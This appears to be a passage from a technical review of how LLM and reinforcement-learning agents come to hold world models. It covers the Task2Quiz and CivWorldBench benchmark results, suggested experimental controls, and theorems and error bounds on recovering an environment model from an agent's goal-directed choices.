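An agent can also succeed without learning much about its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz to measure task success and knowledge of the surroundings separately. An agent first performs tasks in a TextWorld game, such as fetching an apple from another room. It then answers questions about where objects are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box is locked. The benchmark has 30 games, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

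| Agent, with its full history in the prompt | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The agent that completed the most tasks had the lowest quiz score, and the one that completed the fewest had the highest. Changing how a single agent stores its history can also move task completion and quiz score in opposite directions. With a memory system called A-MEM, Qwen3-32B completed only 18.3% of the tasks, but its quiz score rose slightly to 60.3%.

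The answer key weakens this comparison. If an agent never visited the kitchen, the correct answer to a question about the kitchen becomes "not answerable". The quiz score counts such questions along with the rest, so an agent that never left its starting room could score very well by answering "not answerable" to almost every question. Qwen3-32B may have scored well partly because it explored less. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, together with the share of each, would show whether it did.

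The scores for different kinds of question are easier to interpret. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions about location but only 35.9% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. An agent has to try the box to find out, and an efficient agent has no reason to do that if its task doesn't involve the box. Not knowing whether the box is locked causes problems only if a later task depends on it.

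### Which predictions make good advice

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several prediction skills in models and then had the models advise an agent. The tests used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. Freeciv records everything, including facts the players can't see, and can replay a saved game with one fact changed. The models had to forecast how the game would continue, infer hidden facts such as which civilization was most aggressive, and predict the effect of a change, such as adding gold to a treasury.

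The eleven language models usually predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. The benchmark scores the size with

C = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

where d is the real effect and d̂ the predicted one. A model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If the real effect is 10 and the model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, so they would have been closer by predicting that nothing would change. They also shifted their forecasts about as much for dummy changes with little or no real effect.

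In the advice test, the same agent wrote all the original plans. In one version it reviewed its own plan, and in another it received forecasts and advice from one of four models. The researchers then played each plan four times in 36 worlds, for 20 turns each time. The skill scores below measure each adviser's progress from a simple baseline towards an estimated ceiling. The change in game score is relative to self-review.

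| Adviser | Change in game score | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Effects of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four but gave the least useful advice. The models rank in exactly the same order by the usefulness of their advice as by their skill at inferring hidden facts. Sol's advice helped most, even though Sol had the lowest overall score at predicting the effects of changes. Li and colleagues argue that both skills matter, noting that Sol and Opus were also the best at predicting an effect's direction.

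With only four advisers, this result is only suggestive. Four items fall into any given order by chance once in 24 times, and having several skills to compare makes a chance match more likely. The explanation is plausible. In one game, Opus corrected the agent's belief that it was certain to lose a battle and had it spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended raising taxes at the expense of research to pay for defences against an attack that never came. In both cases, good advice depended on what the opponent intended, which a forecast of economic trends doesn't reveal.

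Self-review is a useful control because asking any model to reconsider a plan might improve the plan. In a longer experiment, Kimi's advice raised the average score compared with no assistance. The shorter experiment suggests that some of that gain could have come from rethinking the plan, although the two can't be compared directly because they differ in length.

### Controls for a claim that prediction helps

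Agents trained with and without a world model should get equal amounts of real training data, counting every real interaction used to build the world model. For the synthetic training runs in *From Word to World*, one could give a comparison agent direct access to the 40,000 or 70,000 runs that trained the world model. If researchers train several agents with the same world model, they can divide the number of interactions used to build it among those agents.

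WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar number of real steps. The extra compute is reasonable when real steps are slow or expensive. Otherwise, the comparison agent should get the same compute to use for more practice. In tests of look-ahead, the comparison agent should get the same number of proposed actions and the same amount of reasoning, as in the matched-policy comparisons for robots.

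**Mismatched predictions.** The audit changed the observations used in training, but the same control works when an agent predicts the results of actions before choosing one. A researcher could swap the predicted results among the proposed actions, keeping the amount and style of text the same. If the agent does just as well, it isn't using the link between each action and its predicted result.

*From Word to World* tested its ALFWorld simulator with new layouts and new types of room, and agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real environment. This supports the simulator's accuracy, but doesn't show that it helps agents more in unfamiliar rooms than in familiar ones. WM-PPO's ALFWorld result doesn't show this either, because it combines 140 games in familiar rooms with 134 in unfamiliar ones.

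Actions still have the same effects in new rooms. A harder test would change what an action does, for instance by making the microwave cool objects instead of heating them. The researchers could then update the world model on a few examples without changing the policy. An agent that relies on the predictions should start using the fridge to heat a mug only if the new evidence shows that this works, while an agent that has merely learned to write valid commands would keep going to the microwave.

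## What competent behaviour implies about an internal model

Some researchers try to work out from an agent's success alone what it must have learned about its environment. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *General agents contain world models* points out that their theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator has a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state.

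*General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, its choices contain an approximate model of how the environment behaves. Success at a few tasks implies little, because an agent can complete tasks in a text game, for example, without finding out which boxes are locked.

### The premises

The first premise is that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. The environment is also Markov, meaning the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

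A simple goal is for a certain state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The evaluator can chain simple goals together or offer several chains as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which selects an action based on the goal and the history so far. The theorem requires this policy to be deterministic but makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training.

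Finally, the agent must have bounded regret, which means that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

### The error bound

Under these premises, and for n > 1, an evaluator can use the policy to estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

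| P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a) | ≤ √( 2 P_ss′(a) (1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P_ss′(a) is the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and P̂_ss′(a) is the evaluator's estimate of it. The maximum depth is n and the maximum failure rate is δ.

The bound is widest for a probability of 0.5 and shrinks to zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible. Halving the bound takes about four times the depth. An agent that achieves a quarter of the best success rate (δ = 0.75) has a bound only twice as wide as a perfect agent's. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n plus 1/n.

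The error bound is weak for rare events. Suppose a gripper drops a cup once in 1,000 attempts. For a perfect agent at depth 201, the bound is about 0.003, three times the probability of a drop. The agent could treat the drop as impossible and still meet the premises.

Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even exact transition probabilities don't in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. For instance, they give the success rates of fast and slow grasps, but not whether a slow grasp would have held the cup that just slipped from a fast one.

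### Extracting a probability from choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets.

1. Choose a state s, an action a, a possible result s′, and a number of attempts N.
2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. In both, it must try action a in state s N times. One alternative requires at most k of the attempts to end in s′, and the other requires more than k.
3. Observe the agent's first action. Each alternative requires a different one, so this action commits the agent to one of them.
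4. Repeat with larger values of k, and find the smallest one, k*, for which the agent chooses "at most k".
5. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/N. The proof of the bound above uses k*/N.
6. Do the same for every other combination of state, action and result.

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for its result. The first action adds one more, so N attempts give a depth of 2N + 1.

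Suppose a gripper picks up a cup 30% of the time, and the evaluator asks about the results of ten attempts. The agent can't influence how many succeed, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | More than k |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | More than k |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | More than k |
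| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | At most k |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | At most k |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the formula. The bound is 0.145 at this depth and falls to 0.046 with 100 attempts.

An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.2 must also switch at 3. Switching at 2 would give it only 62% of the best success rate at that point, but it needs at least 80%. If δ is 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so k*/N could be from 0.2 to 0.4.

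### The experiments

*General agents contain world models* tested a simpler version of this procedure, on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The simpler version compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The researchers trained ten agents at each amount of training, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. None of the agents met the theorem's premises, because each had a failure rate of 1 on some goals.

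| Maximum number of attempts in a bet | Average error, 500 training steps | Average error, 10,000 training steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The procedure recovered the environment fairly well from the better-trained agents, so a low average failure rate may be enough in practice. Making the bets longer than 50 attempts hardly helped, and the remaining error probably came from the agents. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 trials is typically wrong by about 3 percentage points.

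These agents used explicit world models to choose between the bets. The extraction procedure had no access to those models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone. The experiment doesn't show that an agent built without a world model would acquire one. The paper mentions existing agents that can pursue goals of this kind, and running the procedure on one of them would be a better test.

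### Short-sighted agents and single tasks

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals, and a second theorem in the same paper shows why. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An evaluator who sees only the choices of such an agent can never rule out this kind of environment, so those choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

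For example, an agent that wants the cup in its gripper at the next step only needs to know which grasp works better. It makes the same choice whether the grasps succeed 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 80%. The longer bets are more informative because they compare one grasp's success rate with a series of thresholds.

An agent with a single long-term task may also need little of the environment, as value equivalence suggests. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how little. They start with complete uncertainty about the transition probabilities, then ask how much an observer learns from being told which deterministic policy is optimal for one reward function. The answer is exactly

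n log₂ m bits

where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. There are mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in the same share of environments.

With 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities. The number of bits is the same for every reward function that doesn't give all states the same reward. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

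### Guarantees for single transitions

Real agents are better at some things than others, so a single failure rate for all goals is a strong assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 at every depth. They take a goal at which the agent falls short and require it to succeed many times in a row. If it does 5% worse than the best policy each time, its chance of succeeding 14 times in a row is less than half the best policy's.

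This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which applies at a fixed depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. But it means we can't expect a real agent to keep the same failure rate as the depth grows without limit.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. Their bets ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. In the gripper example, a perfect agent switches to the smaller number at r = 3, which puts the probability between 3/11 and 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.318. If the agent has a failure rate of δ < 0.5 on these particular bets, the error is at most

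1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ P(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where P is the true probability. For a perfect agent and ten attempts, this gives 0.045 instead of 0.145. But the second term doesn't shrink as N grows. With δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, the new bound is 0.078, while the original is 0.051. The new method is therefore most useful for transitions on which the agent is nearly perfect.

In their experiments, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67% at n = 100, compared with 5.31% for the original theorem. They seem to have used 100 as the number of attempts in their own formula but as the depth in the original. With 100 attempts in both, the original bound would be about 3.7%, so theirs is still much tighter.

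To certify a transition, the evaluator needs to know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The agent's choices imply a range for that probability, and the evaluator certifies the transition if the true value lies in the range. As expected, certified transitions had smaller errors than uncertified ones, because the method selects transitions for agreement with the true probabilities.

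Lu and colleagues ran a more informative test in a maze of 625 cells. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This is only one pair of tasks, but it suggests that certification can show where a plan is likely to work.

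An evaluator can't replace the check against the true probability by looking at behaviour alone. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An evaluator who wrongly assumes the agent is competent may recover that environment instead of the real one.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also argues for partial models. It concludes that agents able to achieve certain outcomes across many tasks must encode a predictive model of part of the world.

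### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing.

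The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if all states look the same. This is because the bets require very little skill. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so only its first choice depends on knowing the probability. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. The extraction therefore tests knowledge of individual probabilities more than the ability to plan or navigate.

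Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can be optimal for such goals without knowing any transition probabilities. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the evaluator can restart the environment and test the agent repeatedly. They show that an agent optimal for enough goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations.

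Nayebi goes further and derives a requirement on the agent's memory. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a closed box contains a key. In one history, somebody put the key inside, and the chance that it is there is 90%. In the other, somebody took the key out, and the chance is 10%. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, the agent must bet the same way, so it will do badly in at least one case. Its regret, averaged over the two, is at least 0.44. An agent with lower average regret must have different memories of the two histories.

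Nayebi's result assumes only that average regret is low, not that regret is limited on every goal. But it shows only that the agent must remember differences that the goals test, so the agent can forget the key if no goal depends on it.

### Information and structure

The main objection to the general-agents theorem is about what it means to contain a model. In the informational sense, an agent has a world model if someone could work out the transition probabilities from its behaviour. In the structural sense, some part of the agent represents states and transitions, and the agent uses that part for many goals. The theorem shows only that agents have a model in the informational sense. *General agents contain world models* says that the result doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan.

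A lookup table shows the difference, as it did for board games. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. A table with ten bets for each combination would have 20,000 entries, each listing the better first action. Another 400 entries could list which action to take in each state to reach any other. An agent that followed these tables would be optimal for every ten-attempt goal the evaluator needs. The evaluator could extract the probabilities from this agent even though nothing in it predicts the next state.

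A common reply is that real systems don't have enough memory for such tables. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a LessWrong discussion, makes this point about tables that imitate an agent in every possible situation. The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so an agent that can handle all of them probably has to compute its answers from something more compact. But this argument is about memory and training, and it doesn't follow from the theorem, because the goals used in the proof would fit in a small table.

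The informational sense is still enough to conclude that a general agent is at least as hard to train as an accurate model, because whoever filled in the table had to know the probabilities. An evaluator can also use the extraction procedure when a company keeps a model's weights private. If the agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the evaluator can recover them with a version of the theorem, and could learn, for example, that the agent overestimates its grip on a cup.

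An engineer who wants to monitor the agent's beliefs as it works, or correct one of them, needs the agent to have a world model in the structural sense. *General agents contain world models* argues that the activations must encode the model because they determine the policy. But the lookup agent consults only one entry at a time, so its activations during a single bet might contain only the answer. The model would then be spread across its responses to thousands of separate goals.

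### Deciding the structural question

Researchers could distinguish a shared model from a table by intervening on the agent's activations. Suppose they edit the activations so that a probe for the gripper's success rate reads 0.6 instead of 0.3. If the agent uses this estimate, the number of successes at which it switches bets should move from 3 to 6 for ten attempts and from 6 to 12 for 20. The agent should also become more willing to pick up the cup itself when the alternative is to call for help. Its bets about unrelated transitions should stay the same. If the agent instead looked up each answer in a table, changing one entry would change only that answer.

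Retraining is another test, and it doesn't require finding the right activations. The researcher could make the real gripper more reliable and train the agent on a few bets about ten attempts. An agent with a shared estimate should then change its answers to bets about 20 attempts and its choices in other tasks that involve grasping. A table would need new training for each of them. If the answers don't change together, the agent may still have a model that this kind of training fails to update, so a positive result is more convincing than a negative one.
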